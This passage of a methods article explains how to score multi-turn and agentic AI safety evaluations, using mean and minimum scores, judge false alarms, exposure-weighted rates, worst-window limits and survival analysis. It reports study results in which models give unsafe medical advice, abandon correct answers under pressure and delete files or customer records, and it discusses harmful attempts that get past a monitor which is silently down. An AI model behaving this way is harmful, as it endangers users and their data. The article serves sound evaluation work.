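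| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 86.4% | 67.8% | 97.2% |

First-turn rates rank the models roughly as any-turn rates do, but they greatly understate how many conversations include unsafe advice. Only 3 of the 28 pairs of models change order between the first-turn and any-turn columns. Two of those pairs involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave unsafe advice in about a quarter of its first replies but in nearly every conversation by the end. Jamil and Schmitt report four reversals because they instead compare first-turn rates with the share of initially safe conversations that later became unsafe.

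Scoring only the last turn ranks the eight models in the same order as the any-turn rate, but it misses many failures because models sometimes return to safe behaviour. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one. Grok 4.3's failure rate is 12.0% by the last turn and 35.6% by the any-turn rate. The earlier failures still matter, because a user who got the name of a drug at turn 2 still has it at turn 3.

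Last-turn scoring would do even worse on Keeman and Keeman's scripts, where scores for all three models routinely returned to between 9 and 10 in the last three turns. Last-turn scoring makes sense when the user acts only on the final output, such as by signing the last draft of a contract, but not for advice that people may follow as soon as they read it.

### Why longer conversations look worse

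The minimum has the same weakness as what reliability engineers call a series system, which fails if any one component fails. A textbook chapter from McGraw Hill gives the example of a car, which needs both its engine and its transmission. If a working component counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the state of the system is the minimum of its components' states. Likewise, a conversation scored by its worst turn is safe only if every turn is safe.

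The probability that a series system survives is the product of its components' probabilities. A US military handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, traces this formula to the team that built Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War. For a conversation of n turns, each with the same failure probability p,

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, this gives 4.9% for a conversation of 5 turns, 18.2% for 20 turns and 39.5% for 50. The increase comes only from having more replies that could fail, since the risk of each reply stays the same.

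The minimum correctly reflects that someone faces a higher risk in a 50-turn conversation than in a 5-turn one. But it misleads when an evaluator uses it to compare the quality of two systems whose conversations differ in length. A developer could then improve the score just by cutting conversations short.

Benchmarks with fixed scripts avoid part of this problem. SafeDialBench gives every model the same dialogues, so comparing models is fair. But comparing jailbreak techniques or languages is fair only if their dialogues are about equally long, because a ten-turn dialogue has more chances of a low score than a three-turn one.

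The formula assumes that turns fail independently. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, states this assumption for series systems in general. Replies in one conversation do not meet it. Applying the formula to GPT-5.4's three turn-level rates from the medical test predicts at least one unsafe reply in 88% of conversations, but the measured figure was 74%. For Grok 4.3, the prediction is 44% and the measured figure was 36%. The formula is useful for seeing how conversation length matters, but in this test it overstates how many conversations contain an unsafe reply.

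### False alarms under the minimum

The judge's mistakes add up over turns by the same formula, as they do over repeated attack attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of flagging at least one reply in a 20-turn conversation where every reply is safe. These mistakes affect the mean much less, since the same judge would raise the measured turn failure rate from 0% to 1%.

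False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 2% of 20-turn conversations contain a real failure and the judge catches all of them, it will flag about 20% of conversations, and roughly nine in ten of those flags will be false. To keep false alarms below 1% of faultless 20-turn conversations, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2,000 safe replies.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per turn is realistic. Physicians also labelled 400 of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations. They found an unsafe reply in 282, the automated judge found one in 264, and the two agreed on 93.5% of conversations. The judge therefore missed 22 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 4 of the 118 in which the physicians found no unsafe reply. That is 3.4% over three turns, or slightly more than 1% per turn. At that rate, the judge would flag about a fifth of faultless 20-turn conversations, though an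 estimate based on four errors is very rough.

In that test, the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms because most of the conversations were unsafe. For a much safer system, false alarms would outnumber misses. If only 1% of 10,000 conversations were unsafe, a judge with the same error rates would miss about 8 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 336 of the 9,900 safe ones.

Scores on a scale have a similar problem, because taking the minimum favors replies the judge scored too harshly as well as replies that were actually bad. Judging one exchange is hard even for doctors. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate single exchanges, the correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41, and the correlation between a doctor's rating and the automated judge's was 0.49.

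Suppose every reply deserves a 9, but the judge's scores are normally distributed around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean stays close to 9 however long the conversation is, but the minimum averages about 7.8 over 5 turns and 7.1 over 20. Cao and colleagues count a score below 7 as a successful attack. By that rule, about a fifth of ten-turn conversations would count as successful attacks even though every reply deserved a 9.

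### Fixed lengths, second checks and worst-k averages

The simplest way to handle differences in length is to compare conversations over the same number of turns. In a scripted test, the evaluator can make every script the same length, as Jamil and Schmitt did with three turns and Keeman and Keeman with ten. In logs of real use, the evaluator can count failures within the first ten turns. For conversations that end sooner, the evaluator needs the methods for measuring time to first failure.

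The turn limit should not be too low. Cao and colleagues found that safety scores dropped markedly after the fourth turn under one jailbreak technique, so a three-turn limit would have missed the drop. Reporting the any-failure rate at several lengths, such as 5, 10 and 20 turns, shows how the risk grows as conversations get longer.

To reduce false alarms, the evaluator can keep the minimum but have a second judge check every flagged turn. In 1,000 faultless conversations of 20 turns, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 200 of the 20,000 replies, few enough for a person to read. If the second check wrongly upholds one flag in ten, the share of faultless conversations counted as failures drops from 18% to 2%. If the second judge is a similar model that repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the share drops only to about 10%.

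A second check of this kind cannot recover failures that the first judge missed, and it may cause more misses by overturning correct flags. The evaluator should therefore also have someone read a random sample of unflagged conversations, especially when the harm is severe.

The other option is a worst-k average, which gives bad turns more weight than the mean does without letting a single score decide the result. *TurnNat* (2026), which measures how naturally two people take turns in spoken conversation, uses a version of it. It averages the worst quarter of a conversation's segments and gives that figure and the overall mean equal weight, so that good segments do not dilute a few very unnatural moments. The calculation works equally well for safety scores.

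A worst-k rule tolerates isolated errors by the judge. If a 20-turn conversation fails only when the judge flags at least two turns, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn fails 1.7% of faultless conversations, compared with 18% when one flag is enough. However, a conversation with exactly one real failure now passes. That may be acceptable for flattery or poor emotional support, but not for instructions on a lethal dose, where the minimum with a second check is better.

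The evaluator must also decide whether k is a fixed number or a share of the turns. With a fixed number, such as two, longer conversations still tend to look worse because the worst two turns are picked from a larger set. With a share, a single failure counts for less as the conversation gets longer. If one reply scores 1 and all the others score 10, the worst-quarter average is 1 in a 4-turn conversation and 8.2 in a 20-turn one.

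Neither version measures whether the bad turns were consecutive. Keeman and Keeman propose measuring "trough duration", the number of consecutive turns for which a model gives unsafe advice before it recovers. In a script where the user tries to manipulate the model into giving unsafe medical advice, GPT-4o's scores repeatedly dropped and recovered, while o4-mini's stayed low for several turns in a row. A worst-3 average would score three separate bad replies the same as three in a row, although a user who gets three in a row sees no safe reply in between that might correct the advice.

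## Weight results by time or exposure

A mean over turns gives every turn the same weight, whether it takes a second or an hour. This works for most chats, but an AI agent may issue dozens of commands in a minute and then wait an hour for a test to finish. A time-weighted average allows for this. With safety scores s₁ to sₙ and durations d₁ to dₙ,

time-weighted average = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

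When the data are counts of failures, the evaluator can instead divide by the amount of use:

exposure-adjusted rate = number of failures / total exposure.

Drug trials often report side effects per unit of time, because some patients take a drug for longer than others. *Safety and tolerability of sitagliptin in clinical studies*, which pooled data from 10,246 patients with diabetes, reports the number of patients with a given side effect per 100 patient-years. It counts only a patient's first event and excludes that patient's time afterward. An AI evaluator can do the same, or can count every failure and the full running time. If a ten-hour run fails once, after an hour, the first method gives one failure per hour and the second gives one per ten hours, so the evaluator should state which method they used.

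### How a short lapse disappears

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding assistants, describes agents that deleted or overwrote working files while trying to repair something. Such a lapse can last only minutes. Suppose an agent works for eight hours, taking 400 actions and producing 2 million tokens. For six minutes of that time, it deletes customer records, which accounts for 20 of the actions and 10,000 of the tokens. Safe work scores 10 and the deletions score 1.

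| Weight | Unsafe share of the run | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5% | 9.55 |
| Hours | 1.25% | 9.89 |
| Tokens | 0.5% | 9.96 |

All three averages are close to perfect for a run that destroyed customers' data. The unsafe share varies tenfold across them and is smallest when weighted by tokens, because delete commands are short.

The choice of weight can reverse a comparison. In a run of the same length, another agent mistakenly makes a private database public with one action, and the database stays public for two hours. This agent looks 20 times safer than the one that deleted records if we weight by actions (0.25% against 5%), but 20 times less safe if we weight by hours (25% against 1.25%).

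Hours are the better weight for the open database, because strangers have more chance to copy the data the longer it stays open. Actions are better for the deletions, because each command does its own damage however long it takes. Tokens mostly measure how much the model writes, which is seldom closely related to harm.

### Runs and steps as exposure

Recent agent evaluations mostly count failures per run. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also defines human interventions per step as total interventions divided by total steps, which gives long runs more weight. If a supervisor steps in once during a 10-step run and never during a 990-step run, the pooled rate is 0.1%, but the average of the two runs' rates is 5%. The pooled rate is more useful for working out how many supervisors a company needs.

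Some runs never give the agent a chance to do harm. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before the agent could act unsafely, often because it could not navigate a website or log in. The benchmark excludes those runs from its unsafe rates, which range from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 328 cases. It reports one rate over all scheduled runs and another over only the runs in which the agent either behaved unsafely or handled the risk safely.

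As an agent becomes more capable, its rate of unsafe behavior over all runs can rise even if its rate among runs that reach a dangerous point stays the same. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely half the time when it reaches such a point. If it gets that far in 60% of runs, it is unsafe in 30% of all runs. A more capable version that gets that far in 90% of runs is unsafe in 45% of all runs. A company estimating how much harm to expect needs the rate over all runs, while a developer checking whether safety training worked needs the rate among runs that reached the dangerous point.

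### Workplace limits on chemicals

Occupational health has dealt for decades with averages that hide peaks. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, describes three kinds of limit in its *Pocket Guide to Chemical Hazards*. One applies to the average concentration over a shift, which is eight hours for the legal limits set by the regulator OSHA and up to ten for NIOSH's recommendations. A short-term limit applies to the average over any 15 minutes, and a ceiling applies at every moment.

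Fifteen minutes is 1/32 of an eight-hour shift. If the limit applied only to the shift average, a worker could breathe a chemical at 32 times the limit for 15 minutes, as long as the air was clean for the rest of the shift.

Many short-term limits are meant to prevent irritation, depression of the nervous system or lasting damage from brief exposure, while ceilings cover effects that occur very quickly above a threshold (Maier, 2005). When there is too little data to set a short-term limit, some organisations use a multiple of the shift average, such as three times.

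For most substances, a limit on the shift average is enough, either alone or with a short-term limit, according to ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a guide from a professional body that publishes exposure limits. For some chemicals, OSHA permits limited peaks above the ceiling, such as five minutes in any two hours, as long as the concentration stays below a higher maximum.

### Glucose targets in diabetes

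Doctors have long judged diabetes control by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. *Leveraging advances in diabetes technologies in primary care* points out that HbA1c does not show the swings within and between days that can lead to acute events such as dangerously low glucose. Wearable sensors now let doctors measure the share of time a patient spends in, above and below a target glucose range.

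An international consensus in 2019 set targets for these shares. The table combines the versions in *Time in range* and *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

| Glucose level | Type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70–180 mg/dL (in range) | More than 70% of the time | More than 50% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Less than 4% | Less than 1% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | Less than 1% | No separate target |
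| Above 180 mg/dL | Less than 25% | No separate target |
| Above 250 mg/dL | Less than 5% | Less than 10% |

A hypothetical patient shows why the low-glucose targets are necessary. The patient spends 20 hours a day at 170 mg/dL and four hours at 50. The mean is 150, which corresponds to an estimated HbA1c of 6.9%, just under the 7% that doctors commonly aim for. Time in range is 83%, well above the target. But the patient also spends 17% of the day below 54 mg/dL, although the target is less than 1%.

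Frail patients with diabetes have a looser target for time in the healthy glucose range and a stricter limit on time below it. An AI evaluator could similarly accept more unhelpful replies to vulnerable users in exchange for fewer dangerous ones.

Reporting each target separately also shows which part of a patient group's glucose control has improved. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed children with type 1 diabetes for two years. The share meeting the time-in-range target rose from 13% to 26%, and the share meeting the target for time below 70 mg/dL rose from 27% to 42%. Only the second increase was statistically significant.

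These targets limit total time, but unlike a 15-minute window, they don't limit how long a single episode lasts. Doctors usually assess them over 14 days, and 1% of 14 days is about 3.4 hours, so a patient could spend three hours of one night below 54 mg/dL and still meet the strictest low-glucose target.

According to *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System*, the consensus is also that sensor data should cover at least 70% of the 14 days. Evaluators of AI agents should likewise report how much of each run they logged and judged, because failures may occur in the parts they missed.

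### Average and specific risk in aviation

Aviation regulators traditionally limit the average risk per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this risk as the number of times a failure is likely to occur over the life of all aircraft of one type, divided by their total flight hours. For example, the target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours.

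Dividing by hours can hide a risk that exists only during part of a flight. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only at landing, with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. Under the guidance, manufacturers must instead apply the limit to the whole flight, as if it lasted one hour, so the fault's probability is five times the limit.

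An average over all flights can also hide the few that take off with an unnoticed fault. FAA (2006) called the risk under such conditions "specific risk", to distinguish it from average risk, and asked an industry working group for a consistent way to handle it. The group found that manufacturers and regulators had been negotiating limits case by case, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Its 2010 report included seven dissenting opinions on hidden faults. In 2020, European regulators adopted rules based on the group's recommendations, and the United States followed with FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September.

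The rule keeps the limits on average risk and adds new ones for hidden faults in the systems of large aircraft:

- No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". Less severe conditions have looser limits.
- Manufacturers must eliminate hidden faults that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure where this is practical, and otherwise minimise how long they stay hidden. This does not apply if the system would meet the main safety limits even with the fault present.
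- Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical. The remaining risk once one hidden fault exists must be "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The combined probability of the relevant hidden faults must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

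Two designs that both average one catastrophe in a billion hours show the effect. In the first, the backup has a hidden fault on 1 flight in 1,000, and the main system fails once in a million hours. In the second, the backup has a hidden fault on 1 flight in a million, and the main system fails once in 1,000 hours. On a flight with a broken backup, the risk per hour is 1 in a million for the first design and 1 in 1,000 for the second, so the new rule rejects the second.

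AI agents can have hidden faults too, such as a monitor that has stopped working. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 run in 1,000, and its monitor catches 99% of attempts when it is working but is down, unnoticed, during 1% of runs. In a million runs, about 20 harmful attempts succeed, half of them in the 1% of runs without a working monitor. The average risk of a successful attempt is 1 in 50,000 runs, but it rises to 1 in 1,000 when the monitor is down. An evaluator should report the failure rate with each safeguard off as well as the overall average.

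The FAA guidance also includes a way to decide how often to check a safeguard. One acceptable approach is to keep the rate of hidden failures multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. If a monitor silently breaks once every 1,000 hours, engineers would have to test it at least once an hour, for example by sending it a fake harmful action.

Aviation's probabilities are harder to apply to AI, because engineers calculate them by combining the failure rates of components that fail independently. The guidance treats failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent. An agent and a monitor built on the same language model might therefore count as one component, since the same trick could fool both.

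### Three limits for an AI agent

These fields suggest giving an agent three limits:

- an average rate, which is all failures divided by all exposure
- a worst-window rate, which is the highest failure rate in any stretch of a stated length
- a ceiling, which is a list of actions that the agent must never take, such as deleting a live database or sending passwords outside the company.

Suppose the failures are mostly minor, such as opening files outside the agent's assigned folder. The company limits violations to an average of 4% of actions. It has no evidence on how bursts of violations cause harm, so it borrows the workplace rule of thumb and allows up to three times that limit, or 12%, in any 20 consecutive actions. Three invented runs of 400 actions each would give the following results.

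| Run | Average | Worst 20 actions | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 violations, evenly spaced | 2% | 5% | Not crossed | Passes |
| 8 violations in a row | 2% | 40% | Not crossed | Fails on the window |
| 1 violation, which deletes a live database | 0.25% | 5% | Crossed | Fails on the ceiling |

The run that deletes the database has the best average of the three. The numerical limits are placeholders because AI evaluators have little evidence about how much misbehaviour is tolerable. Workplace exposure limits, by comparison, are based on toxicology.

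A ceiling specifies what happens after a single breach, such as stopping the agent or blocking its release. Neither a ceiling nor a clean test can show that the probability of a breach is zero, so companies should also enforce the ceiling technically. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* recommends limited permissions, isolated test environments and ways to undo an agent's changes.

A ceiling also requires checking every action. OSHA allows employers who cannot measure a chemical continuously to assess its ceiling as a 15-minute average. An AI company that reviews only samples of its logs also has incomplete measurements, and can miss a breach altogether.

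### How long the window should be

The length of the window affects how serious a lapse looks. The agent that deleted records for six minutes was unsafe for 100% of its worst six minutes, 40% of its worst 15 minutes, 10% of its worst hour and 1.25% of its eight-hour run. A sensible window is the time a person would need to notice the problem and stop it, or the time before the damage becomes permanent, whichever is shorter. For fast agents, it may be better to measure the window in actions than in minutes.

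Windows should slide along the run one action at a time. If the evaluator divides the run into fixed blocks of 20 actions, the eight violations in a row could be split evenly between two blocks, and the worst rate would be 20% instead of 40%.

The worst window, like the minimum over turns, tends to look worse in longer runs. Suppose an agent violates a rule on 2% of its actions, at random. Even with fixed blocks, about 13% of 400-action runs would contain a block with enough violations (three or more) to exceed the 12% limit, as would about 76% of 4,000-action runs. Evaluators should therefore compare worst windows only between runs of similar length, or report the number of breaches per 1,000 actions.

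### Whether late actions deserve more weight

An evaluator could also give later turns more weight, on the grounds that risks build up as an agent works. *SafetyDrift* (2026) supports this. It models a run as a series of states that can end in a safety violation, and describes sequences in which a monitor would probably approve every action if it checked each one separately. It also found sharp "points of no return" for some kinds of task.

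However, these points depended on the type of task, so no single set of weights would suit every run. Weighting turns by position can also change the failure rate considerably. If each of 20 turns is weighted by its number, a single failure gives a rate of 9.5% on the last turn but only 0.5% on the first. Yet an early mistake can be worse because it has longer to do harm, as when a database opened in the first minute of an eight-hour run stays open until the end.

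Weighting actions by their consequences seems better, for example by giving more weight to irreversible ones. An evaluator who only wants to know whether behaviour gets worse over time can compare unweighted failure rates for the beginning, middle and end of the runs.

### When the failure rate changes during a run

An exposure-adjusted rate counts an hour at the start of a run the same as an hour at the end. This is reasonable if the hazard, the probability of failing next given no failure so far, stays constant. *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio* describes this assumption in drug trials, where analysts often compare events per patient-year between groups observed for very different lengths of time.

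If the hazard changes during a run, the failure rate depends on the length of the test. Suppose an agent fails in the first ten minutes of 5% of its runs, and never later. One-hour tests would give about 5 failures per 100 hours, and ten-hour tests would give about 0.5. A developer could therefore make the agent look ten times safer by running longer tests.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of 4 turns and again with a limit of 10, using an automated attacker that tried to make an agent misbehave. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, but the number of unsafe runs per 100 allowed turns fell from 10.8 to 4.9. If the hazard per turn had been constant, about 76% of the ten-turn runs would have been unsafe.

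One likely reason is that the agent fails early in the scenarios that are easy to exploit, and those that remain are harder. The pattern also varied by type of risk. For "long-horizon instability", which involves errors that accumulate over many steps, the unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, so a four-turn test would miss more failures of this kind.

How runs end can matter even more than a changing hazard. A crash, a completed task or a human takeover ends the agent's chance to fail, much as a patient's death rules out later side effects. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, which compared ways of estimating side-effect risks in clinical trials, found that ignoring such competing events appeared to distort the results more than assuming a constant hazard did. An evaluator who reports failures per hour should therefore also report how long the runs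 lasted and why they ended.

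## Measure the time to the first failure

A failure rate averages over a whole conversation or run, so it doesn't show when failures happen. The time to the first failure shows when they start, but many conversations end before any failure. Statisticians call this censoring and handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

### The survival curve

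Let T be the turn of the first failure. Two functions describe it:

survival function: S(t) = probability that T is later than turn t

hazard: h(t) = probability that T is turn t, given no failure before turn t.

A conversation is still free of failure after turn t only if it got through every turn up to then, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses this formula with hazards estimated from data. It estimates the hazard at each turn as the number of conversations that first fail at that turn, divided by the number that reach it without a failure. A conversation that ends early without failing counts in the second number only for the turns it reached.

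For example, suppose an evaluator observes ten conversations with a limit of 20 turns. Four have their first failure at turns 3, 5, 5 and 12. In two others, the user leaves before any failure, after turns 4 and 8. The remaining four reach the limit without a failure.

| Turn | Conversations at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
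| 5 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 90% × 75% = 67.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 67.5% × 80% = 54% |

The estimated survival at turn 20 is 54%. Counting the two departures as safe would give 60%, because six of the ten conversations had no observed failure. Leaving them out would give 50%, because four of the remaining eight had no failure.

The 54% estimate assumes that the two users who left would have faced the same hazard as those who stayed. The true figure for these ten conversations would be 40% if both would have met a failure by turn 20, and 60% if neither would have. Reporting this range alongside the estimate shows how much depends on the assumption. Chance adds far more uncertainty here, since the standard error with ten conversations is about 17 percentage points.

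### The restricted mean

People often want one number instead of a curve. Averaging the four observed failure times gives turn 6.25, but this leaves out every conversation that didn't fail. The median, the turn by which half of the conversations have failed, is undefined in this example because survival never falls to 50%, and it seldom does for a reasonably safe system.

The restricted mean survival time avoids both problems. It is the average time to the first failure up to a chosen limit, with conversations that survive to the limit counted at the limit. It equals the area under the survival curve:

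restricted mean up to turn L = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1).

In the example, survival is 100% for the first three terms of this sum, 90% for the next two, 67.5% for the next seven and 54% for the last eight. The restricted mean is therefore 3 + 1.8 + 4.725 + 4.32, or about 13.8 turns out of 20. If a new version raised it to 15.8, users would get two more turns on average before a failure or the 20-turn limit. The figure means little without the limit, because the same system would score differently over 10 or 50 turns.

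### Hazards and session limits

A company that sees conversations go wrong may want to shorten them. Whether that helps depends on how the hazard changes over time. The three invented systems below all have about 54% survival at turn 20, so reporting that figure alone would make them look the same.

| Hazard per turn | Failure within 10 turns | Failure within one 20-turn conversation | Failure within two 10-turn conversations |
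|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 3% throughout | 26% | 46% | 46% |
| Rising: 1% for ten turns, then 5% | 10% | 46% | 18% |
| Falling: 5% for ten turns, then 1% | 40% | 46% | 64% |

If the hazard is constant across turns, limiting conversations to ten turns only helps if people use the system less, because someone who starts a second conversation to finish the job faces the same total risk. If the hazard rises over a conversation, the limit helps a great deal, because each restart returns the user to the safer early turns. If the hazard falls, the limit increases the risk, because the early turns are the riskiest.

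These figures depend on the assumption that starting again resets the hazard, which may be wrong if the hazard falls only because the risky conversations fail first. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 20% per turn, because of what the user is asking for, and the other half have a constant hazard of 1%. The overall hazard is 10.5% at turn 1, 3.4% at turn 10 and 1.3% at turn 20, although no conversation becomes safer. Statisticians use the term "frailty" for the unmeasured differences that cause this decline. A user with a risky request would bring it to the next conversation, so a session limit would neither help nor harm. An evaluator can check whether starting again resets the hazard by replaying the same scripts with and without a fresh start at turn 10.

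### Three studies of AI systems

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used survival analysis to study when language models abandon correct answers under pressure. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged that answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming expertise. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations still correct after eight rounds as censored. The data contained 36,951 turns.

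Starting with correct answers makes sense for this question but complicates comparisons between models, because the analysis of a weaker model covers fewer and probably easier questions. A safety evaluator who used this approach would have to report first-reply failures separately.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of predicting when a conversation would fail. The usual choice is the Cox model, in which each risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. Accelerated failure time models instead let a factor stretch or compress the time to failure. One common version, the Weibull model, has the hazard

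h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1),

where λ sets the time scale. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and falls if k is below 1.

Li and colleagues concluded that the hazard accelerated in later rounds. An abrupt change of wording or topic between consecutive user messages greatly increased the risk, and its effect varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's main assumption. Accelerated failure time models had about half the Cox model's prediction error (0.18 against 0.34, where 0 is perfect).

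That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Cox models did worse than an uninformed guess. A forecaster who gave every conversation a 50% chance of survival would score 0.25. This suggests a problem with how the models were fitted or scored. Evaluators should also shuffle the order of the messages. If every conversation ends with the most persuasive challenge, the hazard will rise at the end however long the conversation is.

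They also turned the Weibull model into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. Failures would be much rarer in ordinary use. If 1% of conversations failed and these rates held, only about 4 in 100 conversations with an alert would go on to fail.

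#### How the threshold changes the curve

*SaFeR-Steer*, a paper on training models that handle images, shows how much a survival curve depends on the definition of failure. A judge scores each reply's safety from −3 to 3, and the dialogue fails at the first turn that scores below 2. The paper repeats the analysis with other thresholds.

| A reply fails if it scores below | Survival at turn 10, original model | Survival at turn 10, trained model |
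|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

The trained model does far better at every threshold, but its survival rate depends on which threshold is used. Under the judge's instructions, negative scores mean harmful replies, 0 or 1 means a bare refusal, and 2 means a safe refusal that lectures the user. The main threshold is 2, so it counts a bare refusal of a dangerous request as a safety failure. If only harmful replies count as failures, the trained model's survival rate is 80%.

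The same paper shows why censoring matters in a test whose dialogues have different lengths. The smaller original model gave an unsafe reply in 82% of dialogues, which leaves 18% without one, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival to turn 8 is only 6%. Much of the gap probably comes from the short dialogues. Dialogues range from one to ten turns and average 6.3, so many end before the model has had eight chances to fail.

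#### Early and late failures in agents

The largest of the three studies is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). It adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the episode, or wait for a larger one. Eight models completed 84,540 runs under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the agent's assigned persona, whether it saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

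Overall, about 6% of runs ended at the first step, the hazard was low after that, and about 82% of runs lasted to the end. The restricted mean was 16.47 steps. Individual models followed three different patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14. A session limit might help with Llama and Devstral but would do little for Gemini.

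Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated how each condition changed the hazard, using a model in which conditions shift the log-odds of failing at a given step. Giving the agent the persona of a child multiplied the odds by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. Requiring self-questioning raised the odds by 10%. When they removed the personas, most of the early spike disappeared. The hazard in the pooled data therefore fell at least partly because the data mixed fragile and robust conditions, as in the invented example with hazards of 20% and 1%.

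Taking the small reward broke no rule, so these results measure persistence more than safety. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the median failure came at about step 17, but that median probably includes runs that never failed. If half of the failures had come that late, the restricted mean would be above 17 even if all the others had happened immediately.

These studies, together with the falling hazard in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, don't support a single session limit for every system. An evaluator has to estimate the hazard for each system and failure. Estimates for late turns need particular caution because few conversations reach them. In the ten-conversation example, the 20% hazard at turn 12 is one failure among five conversations, so hazards are better estimated over bands of several turns.

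### Completed tasks, takeovers and worried users

The Kaplan-Meier estimator treats every conversation that ends early as if it could have continued. This is reasonable when a log stops because the study period is over, but less so when it stops because of a competing event, such as a completed task or a human takeover, after which the assistant can no longer fail.

With competing events, the standard method is the Aalen-Johansen estimator:

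probability of failure by turn t = sum over turns u up to t of (estimated share of conversations with neither a failure nor a competing event before u) × (first failures at u / conversations at risk at u).

If both early departures in the ten-conversation example were completed tasks, the Aalen-Johansen estimate is 40%, the same as the share of conversations that failed. This figure reflects the actual lengths of the conversations. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives 46%, the share that would fail if every conversation ran for 20 turns. If instead the log cut off the conversation at turn 4 and only the user at turn 8 had finished, the Aalen-Johansen estimate would be 44%, and both 40% and 46% would be wrong.

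A user may leave because the replies are becoming strange, shortly before a serious failure. Treating that departure as ordinary censoring makes the system look too safe, because it assumes that users who leave face the same risk as those who stay. Counting it as a competing event avoids this assumption, but a system can then score better by driving users away before it fails. The evaluator should therefore report the probability of early departure alongside the probability of failure. In the example, 40% of conversations fail, 20% end early without a failure and 40% reach the limit safely. The evaluator can also continue the abandoned conversations with a simulated user to see whether they fail.

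### How far wrong the simple methods were in drug trials

*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* measured how much these choices matter in practice. Ten organisations, mostly drug companies, applied the same software to 17 randomised trials with 200 to 7,171 patients each. For each of 186 types of side effect, the project compared common estimates of its probability with the Aalen-Johansen estimate. The project counted deaths as competing events, along with anything related to the disease or treatment that ended the recording of side effects, such as stopping the drug.

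| Method | What it gets wrong | Average ratio to the Aalen-Johansen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the side effect | Ignores censoring | 0.97 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | Ignores competing events | 1.21 |
| Events per patient-year, converted to a probability | Ignores competing events and assumes a constant hazard | 2.10 |
| The same, with competing events included | Assumes constant hazards | 1.13 |

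The simple share came closest on average, but it was too low by up to a factor of three, while Kaplan-Meier was too high by up to a factor of five. Both of these largest errors came from the same side effect, which 3 of 274 patients had. The simple share was 1.1%, the Aalen-Johansen estimate 3.7% and the Kaplan-Meier estimate 20.8%. Another 197 patients had died or had some other competing event, and Kaplan-Meier treated them as though they could still have the side effect later. With only three cases, even the best of these estimates is very uncertain.

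Twelve of the 17 trials were in cancer, where competing events tend to come early and censoring late. The simple share is more accurate under these conditions, and the SAVVY researchers warn against relying on it elsewhere. In another of their examples, where 63% of patients were censored, the simple share was 5.9% instead of 10.9%.

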